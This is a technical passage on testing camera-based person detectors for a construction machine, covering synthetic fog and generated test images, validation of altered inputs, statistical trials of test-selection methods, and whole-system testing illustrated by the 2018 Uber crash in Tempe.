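Some situations on the construction machine's hard-case list hardly ever appear in recordings. A building site may have only ten foggy mornings a year, and a recording team can't book one in advance. Engineers therefore make test images as well as collect them. They alter real pictures, generate new ones with an image model, or render scenes in a simulator. Each method supplies a correct answer along with the image, which saves labelling:

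| Method | Where the correct answer comes from | What often goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering a real picture, for example by adding fog | The label of the original, which should still apply | The fog hides the person completely |
| Generating a picture from a text | The text given to the image model | The picture doesn't match the text |
| Rendering a scene in a simulator | The program that placed the person also outputs their position and distance | Surfaces, light and camera noise differ from real ones |

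### Altering real pictures

An engineer can test the detector in fog by taking a picture in which it finds a worker, adding artificial fog and running the detector again. The detector should still report the worker as long as they remain visible. Testers call this a metamorphic test because it checks a relation between two outputs. If the detector had already missed the worker in the original picture, a miss in the foggy version couldn't be attributed to the fog.

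The way a program adds fog can decide the result. According to the usual formula, fog changes a pixel's brightness from I to

I′ = t × I + (1 − t) × F, with t = exp(−3d/V),

where F is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. Suppose V is 50 m and F is 200. A worker in a dark jacket (brightness 40) stands 10 m away, in front of a wall (brightness 120) that is 30 m away. The jacket's brightness rises to 112 and the wall's to 187, so the contrast between them hardly changes, from 80 to 75. A simple filter that treats the whole picture as if it were 10 m away cuts the contrast to 44. The detector may then miss a worker whom it would find in real fog.

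Altering each image in a video separately makes misses look independent when they are not. Suppose a patch of mud hides the worker in 30% of positions. If the program places the patch at random in each image, the patch hides the worker in both of the first two images in only 9% of encounters. Real mud stays in place from one image to the next, so it hides the worker in both images in close to 30% of encounters.

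Detectors often perform poorly on altered images. *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* degraded the images of three public collections in many ways, and the performance of a range of standard detectors fell to as little as 30–60% of its original level. Repainting the training images in other visual styles made the detectors much more robust. But a large drop on altered images indicates a problem with the product only if those images resemble what its camera will record.

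### When a failure is not evidence

If artificial snow completely hides a worker, the detector is right to return no box, even if the label marks one. If the program draws snowflakes inside a closed cab, the image shows a scene that could never occur. Failures on such images lead developers to look for faults that don't exist, and passes take up part of the test without checking anything the product will meet.

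If the fog in a test image is so thick that a human can't see the person, the network is not at fault for missing them. But if fog that thick occurs on building sites, the engineers have to exclude it from the ODD or add a sensor that works in it.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) measured how common invalid images are at their partner company, SmartInside AI, and built a program to filter them out in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. SmartInside AI sells software that finds anomalies in pictures of power grids and construction sites. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well its software would work in Canadian weather. It added rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles, using an image model that edits pictures according to written instructions. It made light, moderate and heavy versions of each kind of weather,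 for a total of 7,623 altered pictures.

Two trained labellers compared each altered picture with its original and rejected those with missing parts, severe distortion or invented objects. The researchers discarded any pictures the two disagreed on. Experts from the company then checked that the accepted pictures still showed the same defects, since a model that adds snow may also remove the crack from an insulator. Of the 6,493 pictures that remained, 54.2% were valid, so almost half the tests would have been wasted if a team had used them all unchecked.

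The program HiL-TV calculates 13 measures of how an altered picture differs from its original. Some compare pixels, and others compare features from pretrained networks. A classifier learns from hand-labelled pairs which combinations of values indicate a valid picture. It then labels the pairs it can classify with high confidence, and a person labels some of the uncertain ones. The program retrains the classifier with the person's labels and repeats the cycle until every pair is labelled.

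Ghobari's team compared HiL-TV with two earlier validators that each apply a threshold to a single measure. One uses visual information fidelity (VIF), the image-quality measure from Hu and colleagues' experiment on human eyesight. The other uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce the original pictures, and rejects pictures that the network reproduces badly. The team gave all methods hand labels for 25%, 50% or 75% of the pairs. They repeated each comparison 20 times, on the power-grid pictures and on 1,574 pairs of small photographs.

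HiL-TV sorted 97.0% of the remaining pairs correctly on average. Of the pictures it accepted, 96.7% were valid, and it accepted 99.5% of the valid ones. Combining several measures improved accuracy by an average of 4.6% over the VIF validator and 15.0% over the autoencoder. Asking a person about doubtful pairs added another 7.5%. The researchers concede that the autoencoder probably did badly on the power-grid pictures because they hadn't adapted its design to those pictures.

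The 97.0% therefore depends on people labelling at least a quarter of the pairs. SmartInside AI was more interested in how much labelling it could save. On the company's own pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy with 19.5% of the pairs labelled by hand, and 99% with 43%. Both figures count the hand-labelled pairs as correct, so with 19.5% labelled by hand, the program got about 5% of its own decisions wrong. The experiment also looked up existing labels instead of asking a person, so the "hand" labelling contained no mistakes. Accuracy will probably be lower in daily use, with real people and with the pictures on which they disagree.

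Even after a good validator has filtered the pictures, many of the detector's failures can be false, because detectors fail more often on invalid pictures. Suppose the validator accepts 1,000 pictures, of which 33 are invalid. If the detector fails on 80% of the invalid pictures and 5% of the valid ones, there will be 26 false failures and 48 real ones. More than a third of the failures are false, so somebody should still check each one before the developers start work on it.

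### Testing an industrial road detector

Lacroix makes a detector that finds vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in images from cameras at road junctions. Cities use different cameras, so the company wanted to know whether the detector would still work when the camera changed. The testers had to test the detector without access to its internals, so Lacroix did not have to share sensitive information.

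A first study, *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System*, compared a road object detector's results on altered images with those of reference models. It found room for improvement in the detector's robustness and in the metrics used to measure it. Wozniak, Duong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Testing of an Industrial Road Object Detection System*, then tested changes in hardware and software and examined whether retraining with altered images improved results. Such retraining is sensible, but a network trained with one blur filter may cope with that filter and still fail when a real camera blurs the picture. The next test therefore needs alterations that were not used in training, or real recordings.

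*Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems* (2024) turned this experience into a procedure. The tester first lists what could change in the equipment and chooses an image alteration to represent each change. For example, motion blur represents a slow shutter, and coloured fringes represent a cheap lens. The tester then ranks the changes by multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for exposure, likelihood and severity. The slow shutter scores 1 × 2 × 5 = 10. Its exposure and likelihood are low because cameras rarely change and are calibrated first, but its severity is high because a failure could cause accidents until someone corrects the camera.

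The training images were taken in France and Vietnam, by day and by night, but all 2,645 test images were taken in France in daylight. Blurring the test images can't show how well the detector works in Vietnamese traffic or in darkness. One tester who discussed the procedure gave turning day into night as an example of an alteration that is too complex and costly to automate.

According to the procedure, the usual metrics are not equally useful for every product. For the road detector, the number of missed objects matters more than mAP and should be close to zero. Testers also need to decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable. In a group discussion, three of the five engineers and testers from Kereval, the company that helped develop the procedure, agreed that setting this threshold was difficult.

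The proposed answer is to let the permitted drop grow with the size of the alteration. If P is the performance on the originals, P′ the performance on the altered images and d the distance between the two sets, the detector passes if

|P − P′| ≤ ε(d).

The researchers also applied this rule to a detector that finds lesions in CT scans. An expert judged that images become significantly harder for people to interpret at a distance of about 0.25. Up to that point, the rule allows the detector's average precision to drop by 0.01, and beyond it, by an amount equal to the distance. Average precision fell from 0.340 to 0.246 at a distance of 0.154, so the detector clearly failed. But at a distance of 0.26, the rule would let it fall to 0.08, so a nearly useless detector would pass. A company should choose a rule without such a jump and apply it to missed people rather than average precision.

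The distance measure is also questionable. For the road detector, the researchers used 1 − SSIM, where SSIM (structural similarity) is 1 for identical images. Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj (2021), in *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems*, tried SSIM on five pictures with a standard detector. Fog reduced the similarity of one picture to 0.41, yet the detector still recognised everything. Changing pixels in another picture reduced it only to 0.93, but the detector no longer recognised the distant objects. Five pictures prove little, but they give testers reason to check the measure before using it to set a pass mark.

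Wotawa and colleagues developed their framework for a system that inspects riblets, tiny grooves that reduce drag on aircraft surfaces. Besides testing robustness, meaning that the system gives the same answer after a mild change to the image, they want to test that it reports an error after a severe one, such as a black image from a broken lamp. The construction machine needs both tests, because its software has to prompt the driver to clean the lens when a patch of dirt exceeds the limit.

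### Generating images from written requirements

Adding fog or blur to a picture can't put a kneeling worker into it. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, generate whole pictures from requirements of the form "if …, then the component shall …". One example, derived from Virginia's traffic law, is that if a vehicle is within 10 m, in front and in the same lane, the driving network shall not accelerate. The "if" part describes the pictures to generate, and the "then" part defines which outputs are correct. The method has three steps:

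1. A program labels the training images with the terms used in the requirements, such as "within 10 metres". For driving scenes it derives them from a graph of the objects and their positions. For photographs it can use a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures.
2. The researchers select the images that satisfy the "if" part and use them to adapt Flux, a published image model with 12 billion weights. They train only a small add-on, which took about 80 minutes per driving requirement on one processor.
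3. The adapted model generates 1,000 pictures from the text of the "if" part. The network under test processes them, and a program checks each output against the "then" part.

Without the adaptation, Flux produced driving scenes with oncoming cars and shifting camera positions that didn't match the training images.

The main experiment covered 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and driving. On average, 91.9% of the generated pictures matched the "if" part of the requirement, and 82.3% did for driving, as judged by classifiers that make some mistakes. The pictures revealed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. For each requirement where more than a tenth of the tests failed, the researchers inspected 30 failures and estimated a false-positive rate below 11.5%.

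These false-positive rates are easy to misread because they are the share of false failures among all tests, including those the network passed. For example, one requirement is that the car accelerates at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 m ahead. All 30 inspected failures of this requirement showed a vehicle within 10 m, so not accelerating was correct. The reported false-positive rate is only 11.3% because most tests passed. A company should ask what share of the failures is false, which here was 100% of those inspected.

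The researchers suspect that the image model hadn't learned the distance precisely. They removed pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 m ahead from its training data and generated 1,000 new tests. Only one failed, and that failure was also false. Errors of this kind would be especially troublesome for the construction machine, whose warning zone ends at 10 m.

Another group of failures revealed a gap in a requirement. In these images, the network didn't slow down for a red light, but the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add a distance to the requirement.

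The driving pictures and the data used to train the driving network both came from a simulator, so "realistic" means similar to the simulator's pictures, which limits the evidence for a real product. The method also needs example pictures to adapt the image model, so a manufacturer with no pictures of kneeling workers cannot adapt it for that case. The text specifies that a person is present but not exactly where, so the pictures can test whether the detector reports a person but not whether it places the box correctly.

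### Whether these failures also happen in reality

A simulator solves the labelling problem because the engineers specify each scene themselves. They can place a worker exactly 9.5 m away, kneeling, with half the body behind a pallet, and repeat the scene in any light. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) used simulation to improve the vision networks of industrial robot arms, then tested them on about 100 real images for each of two production tasks. The improved networks did better than the originals on the real images, but scores were substantially lower for the second task than for the first.

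Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) compared simulated and physical failures directly in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They tested a small wheeled robot whose network turns camera images into steering commands. A search program looked for small circles of noise that disturb the steering across many images, concentrating on the parts of the image that influence the network most. The researchers ran these disturbances in a simulator and tried a selection on the real robot.

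Of the failures predicted by the simulator, 95% also happened on the real robot, but the simulator predicted only 67% of the real robot's failures. A predicted failure was therefore a good reason to investigate, but passing in this simulator was weak evidence of safety. The 95% figure may partly reflect the search, which had already picked out harmful disturbances. The study tested steering, and the results could differ for a person detector.

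An earlier comparison, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), was less favourable to simulation. It tested self-driving software in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. Adversarial alterations worked much more easily on the simulated images. The resulting failures did not correlate with real-world failures, and the simulation overestimated how many would occur. The two studies used different vehicles and disturbances, so a manufacturer cannot assume from either that its own simulator will predict real failures.

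*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) makes the most optimistic claim about weather, that researchers needn't go out to photograph adverse conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. It tested networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, and found a very strong positive correlation between their scores on artificially degraded images and their scores on real images taken in such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same comparison in almost the same words, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

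This conclusion goes too far for a safety test. Suppose three detectors miss 2%, 4% and 6% of people in artificial fog, and 10%, 20% and 30% in real fog. The correlation is perfect, but each detector misses people five times as often in real fog. Artificial weather may therefore help a company choose between detectors without showing how well the chosen one will work in real weather. A correlation between average scores also doesn't show that the networks fail on the same scenes.

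*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) proposes a closer check, which uses the labels of a real image to generate an artificial twin with the same objects in the same places. The tester then compares the network's performance on each pair and checks whether the network confuses the same classes in both sets. The paper treats agreement only as a qualitative indicator that the results transfer. The construction machine's manufacturer could use the idea by adding artificial fog to a clear recording of a walk-in, then recording another walk-in at the same place on a foggy day.

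### A worked case with 1,000 foggy images

Suppose the manufacturer's engineers add fog to 1,000 pictures in which the detector found a worker, and the detector now misses the worker in 120 of them. Two people examine these 120 pictures and find that 48 (40%) are invalid, either because the fog hides the worker completely or because it unrealistically obscures a nearby worker more than a distant crane. That leaves 72 failures to investigate.

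A reported failure rate of 7.2% in foggy images would be wrong even for this set. Nobody has checked whether the 880 images in which the detector succeeded are valid. If all of them are, it failed on 72 of 952 valid images, or 7.6%. If 30% of them are invalid, it failed on 72 of 688, or 10.5%.

Checking every picture would settle that figure, but the engineers still wouldn't know how often the product fails in real fog, because they chose how thick to make the fog in the pictures. Suppose a third of the pictures have light fog, a third moderate and a third heavy, and 60 of the 72 valid failures are in heavy fog. If two thirds of the pictures had heavy fog and the rest were split equally between light and moderate, the same detector would have produced about 126 valid failures. To get a failure rate for real use, the engineers would need to know how often each density occurs on site while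 people are near the machine. They would also need to confirm that the detector reacts to artificial fog as it does to real fog. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that there is no standardised way to measure robustness and so define the limit of safe operation as the weather worsens.

The engineers can still group the 72 failures by likely cause, such as light clothing against bright fog, and plan walk-ins for the next foggy mornings around the largest groups. If the manufacturer allows the detector to miss at most 1% of people in fog, it still needs 299 encounters in real fog without a miss, no matter how many artificial pictures the detector has passed.

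## Checking a test method before a company relies on it

Researchers mostly evaluate methods for selecting or generating test images on public collections, with networks whose internals they can inspect and failures they define themselves. The construction machine's manufacturer has its own camera, its own network and one kind of failure that matters most, so it has to check a method on its own recordings before relying on it. It can learn little from other companies' experience. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), a preliminary study based on surveys and interviews, notes that there is hardly any evidence on how well such methods work in practice.

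### How Axis Communications looked for a method

*Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to find suitable research for one product, software that counts people in shopping malls and public squares. A team at Axis Communications, a Swedish maker of network cameras, develops the software. Four of its engineers and managers worked with four researchers from Lund University and the research institute RISE to write and rank 12 questions about testing it.

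The team's top question was how to test the dataset. They wanted to find wrong labels, check whether the images covered enough different scenes and matched the conditions of use, and detect bias in the split between training and test images. Their next priorities were additional measures of accuracy and ways to generate new test cases.

The researchers went through 180 papers that three earlier surveys had collected. They marked 92 as potentially relevant to at least one of these three questions, and 35 as relevant to the top one. On closer reading, only five of the 35 remained. The researchers had dropped papers that generated new images instead of examining existing ones, monitored the inputs during use, or defended networks against attacks. They had also dropped methods that didn't work for images or for neural networks trained on labelled data. None of the remaining five fitted Axis's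 problem as it stood:

| Idea in the paper | Response at Axis |
| --- | --- |
| Plant faults in the training data, the program or the network, and see whether the test data expose them | Interesting, but perhaps too slow for Axis's data |
| Measure how surprising each test image is compared with the training images | Not relevant to the counting team; another team tried it |
| Rank test images by confidence, uncertainty and surprise | Possibly useful; nobody had yet considered confidence or uncertainty |
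| Judge whether the training data are complete by the units they activate | Designed for automated driving, so it needs further study |
| Predict the next video image and flag moments when the prediction fails | Not so important for counting people, possibly vital for security products |

Scale was a recurring objection. The researchers who proposed planting faults had tested the idea on two collections of tiny images, about 32 × 32 pixels each. Axis works with 100,000 to 10 million images, mostly in Full HD, with about 2,000 times as many pixels each.

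The other team at Axis wanted to use surprise adequacy to decide which additional images to collect. After comparing it with several other measures, the team instead chose a method for finding mislabelled images, partly because the surprise calculation didn't scale to that much data. The chosen method came from a 2020 paper outside the 180. Song and colleagues had found nothing among the 180 papers for identifying wrong labels, which was part of the top question. They found no match partly because the three surveys they used covered research on testing, while people who work on training networks had published a solution under another name. A company should search for its problem ("mislabelled images") as well as for "testing".

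The study covers one team and includes papers only up to about 2020, but a similar exercise at a car company had a similar outcome. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners, whose two most pressing questions were how to test a car driven by a single network from sensor data to steering, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers kept 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen of these present ways to generate dangerous driving scenarios, and only one deals with completeness.

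### Why one company's verdict doesn't transfer to another product

Even within Axis, a method can be useless for one product and valuable for another. The counting software only has to be right on average. If 1,000 people walk into a mall in an hour, and the software misses 20 of them but counts 20 reflections as people, the total is still exactly right. The team considers both kinds of error equally bad and uses the F1 score, which here is 0.98. Missing one person in a strange hat changes the hourly count by 0.1%, which is acceptable.

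Axis also sells products that detect intruders. A burglar who crawls under the camera is also one person in 1,000, but missing him is the failure the customer paid to prevent. Methods that search for rare and strange cases therefore matter far more for intrusion detection than for counting, although both products look for people in images from similar cameras.

For the construction machine, as for the intrusion detector, a miss and a false alarm don't cancel out. The machine's manufacturer therefore shouldn't reject the video-prediction method just because the counting team had little use for it. But this difference from counting isn't enough reason to adopt the method, because the whole image changes when an excavator moves, which makes the next image harder to predict.

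### What developers use

For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers at ten companies, surveyed 100 people and compared their needs with 98 research papers. Most research tested single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, but 69% of respondents worked on systems with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Research also concentrated on road images, while only 8% of respondents worked on systems that used only images. In a system that combines camera, radar and laser data, a tester who adds a pedestrian to the camera image must add it to the radar and laser data too, or the sensor data will be inconsistent.

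More than half of the respondents worked at universities or research institutes, and only about 5% of the people invited gave usable answers, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to industry. They also become outdated. Five years later, the car company in the 2026 review put single-network driving at the top of its list, so a method that suited few products when it appeared may suit more now.

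Program code shows what developers do, not only what they report. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues examined 398 open-source projects that train their own models and found 2,018 relevant test files in 146 of them. Smoke tests, which check little more than that the program runs without crashing, appeared in 46.2% of the files. Metamorphic tests, which check a relation between two outputs, made up 3.3%, and no file measured neuron coverage.

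A language model sorted the files into these categories. When two of the researchers classified 35 of the files, they chose the same category as the model for only 17, though they considered most of its other answers defensible. Small differences between categories therefore mean little, but the gap between 933 files with smoke tests and 67 with metamorphic tests is large.

The same researchers surveyed 100 practitioners, and 75% said they used metamorphic testing. The survey result may differ from the file counts partly because each file was assigned only one category, and partly because company code differs from open-source code. Respondents may also have used the term loosely. When a supplier says that most developers already use a technique, the customer should ask how that was measured.

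For *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024) read the tests of 11 open-source projects by hand. They identified 15 categories of testing strategy and 17 properties that developers test, such as correctness, consistency and efficiency. But developers frequently tested only 20% to 30% of these properties, and many projects relied on only a few strategies.

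Few people have had the chance to discover the faults of a rarely used test method, so the manufacturer may be the first to encounter them. But neither study of program code shows that the rarely used methods fail. Hardly any of the projects studied are safety products, and a set of labelled recordings or a staged walk-in wouldn't appear in a test file.

### Stating the decision and checking the preconditions

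A trial has to begin with the decision the method will support. For the construction machine, this might be: "Each month, choose 500 of 10,000 recorded images for labelling, so that the developers see as many missed people as possible." This wording rules out using the result as a miss rate and shows which published results are relevant. Selection methods can be used for finding faults, estimating accuracy or retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the methods in their 2026 comparison, earlier studies had examined nine for one of these purposes, five for two and none for all three.

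The engineers can then eliminate many methods without running them:

| Precondition | What to ask | For the construction machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Does the method need the network's units, its training images or copies saved during training? | If the supplier delivers a closed file, only methods that work with images and boxes qualify |
| Task | Does it work for detectors or only for classifiers? | It has to rank images for which the detector returns no box |
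| Labels | How many labelled images does it need before it starts? | The annotators can label 500 a month in total |
| Computing time | How long does it take per image at full size? | At 0.5 s per image, one week's 1.44 million images take 200 hours |

A week has only 168 hours, so one computer running such a method would fall further behind every week. The engineers would first have to cut the recordings down, for example to one image per encounter, and then test this selection step together with the method.

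### Baselines and known failures

The trial compares the method with random selection and with simple baselines that an engineer could set up in an afternoon. One such baseline sorts images by how close the highest-scoring rejected box comes to the confidence threshold. Another picks images recorded at dusk. Every method selects up to 500 images from the same 10,000. Without the simple baselines, the company couldn't tell whether a complicated method works better than sorting a list.

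To score the methods, the engineers need images in which they already know the detector missed someone. These can come from drivers' reports, near misses and reviewed recordings. Reusing such recordings is common in automated driving, where 55% of the people Lou and colleagues surveyed said that simulators can replay data from real drives to test a new release.

A replay is fair only if it uses the version of the network that failed. If the developers have since trained the network on the 40 images, it will probably detect the people in them, and a method that looks for doubtful images will rightly not flag those images. The person who sets up the method also must not know which images contain the failures, or the settings will fit those images.

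Before its first sale, the manufacturer has no failures from the field to check the method against. It can use misses by earlier prototypes or plant faults. If it trains the network itself, it can train a copy on images without kneeling workers, then check whether the method picks images of kneeling workers for labelling. This is a hard test because the copy may be confidently wrong about those images.

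### Forty known failures in 10,000 images

Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 images, each from a different encounter, and knows of 40 in which the detector missed a person. Labelling 500 images at random should find two of the 40, since 500 is a twentieth of the total. The trial has this result:

| How the 500 images were chosen | Known failures found | Share of the 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random (expected) | 2 | 5% |
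| Sorted by closeness to the threshold | 11 | 28% |
| New method | 14 | 35% |

The new method is clearly better than chance. Random selection would find five or more of the failures in only about one trial in 20, and would practically never find 14. But 40 failures are a small sample, and the 95% interval for the share of failures the method finds runs from about 22% to 50%. That interval assumes that the failures are independent. If they come in ten groups of four similar cases, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide only as much information as 16 independent failures, and the interval widens to between 17% and 59%.

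The evidence that the new method beats the sorted list is much weaker. Suppose both found the same nine failures, the new method found five others, and the list found two others. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur in 45% of trials. The manufacturer has good evidence for using some kind of selection, but hardly any for choosing the more complicated new method over the list.

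The result is even weaker evidence about failures that nobody knows of. A driver usually reports a miss because he saw the person himself, so the 40 known failures probably include many in good light and few in rain at night. The first interval accounts for chance in a sample of 40, but not for how those failures were found. If the images contain another 60 failures that nobody noticed, and the new method picks only three of them, it has found 17% of all 100 failures, which is below the bottom of that interval.

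If the annotators find new failures among the other 486 images the method picked, that would show that it can find unreported failures, but not what share of them it finds. To estimate that share, the engineers have to label a random sample of the images it left out, as described in the section on selection methods.

The engineers should examine the 26 known failures that the method missed as carefully as the 14 it found. If 15 of the 26 show people kneeling or bending, the engineers need another way to find such cases, for instance by searching the recordings made around trenches.

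### A new site and a retrained network

The engineers should repeat the trial on recordings from another site without changing the method's settings. Axis calculates a separate F1 score for each scene because its cameras' surroundings differ so much, and those differences may affect a selection method just as strongly. A new site will provide few known failures at first. If the method finds three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 60%, so a trial this small can reveal that the method fails completely at the new site but can't confirm the original 35%.

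The developers will use the 14 failures to retrain the network. If this works, the remaining failures will mostly be of kinds the method overlooked, so the share it finds is likely to fall with each round of retraining, even though the method hasn't changed. The engineers therefore need to repeat the trial on the retrained network, using that version's failures, before they base next year's labelling plans on the 35% figure.

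### Counting the hours

At 20 seconds per image, labelling 500 images takes 2.8 hours. To find 14 of the 40 known failures by random selection, the annotators would have to label about 3,500 images, which takes 19.4 hours. The new method saves 16.7 hours a month. If an engineer needs 80 hours to install it and four hours a month to maintain it, it starts saving time overall in the seventh month.

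The new method saves less time when compared with the sorted list than with random selection. Suppose the annotators would find the 14th failure after checking 700 images on that list. Each month, the new method would then save them 200 images, or 1.1 hours, but take four hours of an engineer's time. It would take more time than it saves, however well it compares with random selection.

The manufacturer should weigh the severity of the failures as well as the hours spent, because failing to detect a worker matters more than losing an afternoon. If the five failures that only the new method found are all cases where the detector drew no box around a person, that alone may justify the hours it takes. The manufacturer should then record finding such failures as the method's purpose and test it on new ones.

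### Deciding beforehand when to drop the method

After several weeks of work on a method, engineers will find reasons to keep it. They should therefore agree on the conditions for dropping it before they run it for the first time. For the construction machine, they might drop it if:

- it finds fewer than 8 of the 40 known failures
- it finds fewer than five more than the sorted list
- it does no better than the sorted list at the new site or after retraining
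- it takes more hours than it saves

The limit is set at eight failures because a company may try several methods. Suppose the engineers test 15 methods that are all no better than chance. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one finds five or more failures, and so looks worth buying, is 52%. The probability that at least one finds eight or more is about 1%.

Under these rules, the manufacturer drops the new method and uses the sorted list. The trial was still useful, because the sorted list finds more than five times as many known failures as random selection and costs almost nothing.

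### Who has to run it

In the survey by Cannavale and colleagues, the most common reason practitioners gave for not using specialised tools was that they preferred their own checks with tools they already had (40%). The next most common reasons were that the tools fit poorly with the way they work (36%) and were too costly to integrate (30%). Only 18% didn't know of any suitable tool, so better advertising would not change much. One respondent's team had written its own tools to avoid dependencies it couldn't control.

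This worry also applies to a manufacturer that sells excavators for ten years. The code for a research method often comes from a doctoral student who later leaves, and an update to a library it relies on may break it. The company needs an engineer responsible for the method and a colleague who can take over. Before adopting the method, the manufacturer should give the instructions to a test engineer who had no part in the trial and ask them to reproduce the list of 500 images. If the engineer can't do this in a day or two without help, the method depends on one person.

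The method also has to fit into the company's existing test routine. Axis runs a small set of tests whenever someone changes the software, a larger one every night and the largest every week, and it tests both the software alone and the actual hardware. A selection method that needs three days of computing can't be part of the nightly run, but a simple check of the method can, such as ranking 100 stored images and comparing the order with last month's. If the order has changed but the network hasn't, something in the method has broken. The engineers should store the version of the method with every list it produces, which will also help when an outside assessor asks how they chose the images.

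### What to ask of a supplier or researcher

Borg and colleagues rated the papers in their literature review separately for scientific rigour and for relevance to industry. A buyer can judge a supplier's evidence in the same way, because a careful experiment on handwritten digits and a careless one on a building site have opposite weaknesses. A supplier should be able to provide:

- the number, size and origin of the images, and whether they came from sites or cameras that had no part in developing the method
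- results for random selection and a simple baseline with the same number of labels
- the number of separate causes behind the failures it found, and the kinds of failure it missed
- the settings, and the data used to choose them
- the computing time on a named processor, and the hours people spent

Evidence from new sites will often be missing. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on test selection, and 23 used a dataset's original test images or texts. Only two tested natural changes in the data, and none tested a change in how common each class is, as would occur at a site where far more people kneel.

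If the supplier can't provide such results, the manufacturer can offer a blind trial. It sends the 10,000 images and the detector's boxes, without revealing which images contain the 40 failures, and the supplier returns a list of 500 images within an agreed time. Neither company has to disclose how the supplier's method works or where the manufacturer's product fails. The manufacturer can reuse the images with several suppliers, as long as it tells each one only how many of the failures were on its list.

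## Testing the complete product

The tests described so far are offline tests, which means they score the construction machine's detector on recorded images. A timely warning also depends on the processor, the software that follows people from one image to the next, the camera mount, the buzzer and the driver. In online testing, the network runs inside the system, and its outputs affect which images it receives next.

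### What changes inside the machine

On the developers' computer, the detector takes 80 ms per image, so a detection in either of the first two images triggers a warning within 300 ms. Suppose the processor in the machine slows down in the heat and needs 140 ms. A detection in the first image still triggers the warning after 240 ms, but a detection in the second triggers it after 340 ms, so only the first image can produce a warning in time. With a miss rate of 5% per image and a correlation of 0.5 between misses, the share of missed encounters rises from 2.6% to 5%.

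The delay can also build up. Images arrive every 100 ms, so if the software puts them in a queue, each one waits 40 ms longer than the one before. After a minute, the warnings come 24 s late. An offline test that compares the boxes with the labels would not reveal this, because the boxes are all correct.

Movement affects the distance estimate. When a reversing machine brakes, its rear dips. If a camera mounted at a height of 2.3 m tilts down by 1° as a result, a person 9.5 m away appears to be 10.3 m away, outside the warning zone. Vibration also blurs the image, and dust on the lens reduces the image's contrast. Either can lower a person's score below the product's threshold.

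The driver then has to react to the warning. The earlier calculation for a machine and a worker approaching each other assumed a reaction time of 1.5 s and left a margin of 2.3 m, which they cover in less than 0.8 s. A driver who takes 2.3 s to react will therefore hit the worker even if the warning was on time. If drivers are that slow in 5% of such encounters, 500 in every 10,000 will end in a collision, while the perception component may miss no more than 8 in 10,000.

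### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed what the system had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
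| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time its classification of her changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

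A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m by braking within the system's own limits. The system recognised the danger only 1.2 s before impact, when it could no longer stop the car in time within those limits. It then suppressed braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms.

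The tracking fault was one of several causes. The operator was looking down until about a second before the impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber's system also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking on, and it prevented the collision in 17 of them, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

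The construction machine could have a similar fault. Suppose its buzzer sounds only after the detector reports a "person" in two consecutive images, and the detector alternates between "person" and "vehicle" for a worker carrying a board. The detector draws a box around him in every image, but the buzzer never sounds. The engineers can find this fault by replaying such sequences through the complete software and checking for the warning instead of the boxes.

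### From recordings to working machines

Testing the complete product usually proceeds in stages, each with more real parts than a purely offline test:

| Stage | What is real | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded data on the product's processor | Processor and software | The effect of a warning on what happens next |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the control unit, wiring and buzzer | Real light, dirt and vibration |
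| Closed-loop simulation | The software, and sometimes the control unit | Anything missing from the models of the scene, machine and driver |
| Staged trial | The whole machine and a real person | Rare situations and natural behaviour |
| Field trial without control of the machine | The machine, site and work | How drivers react to warnings, if the buzzer is off |

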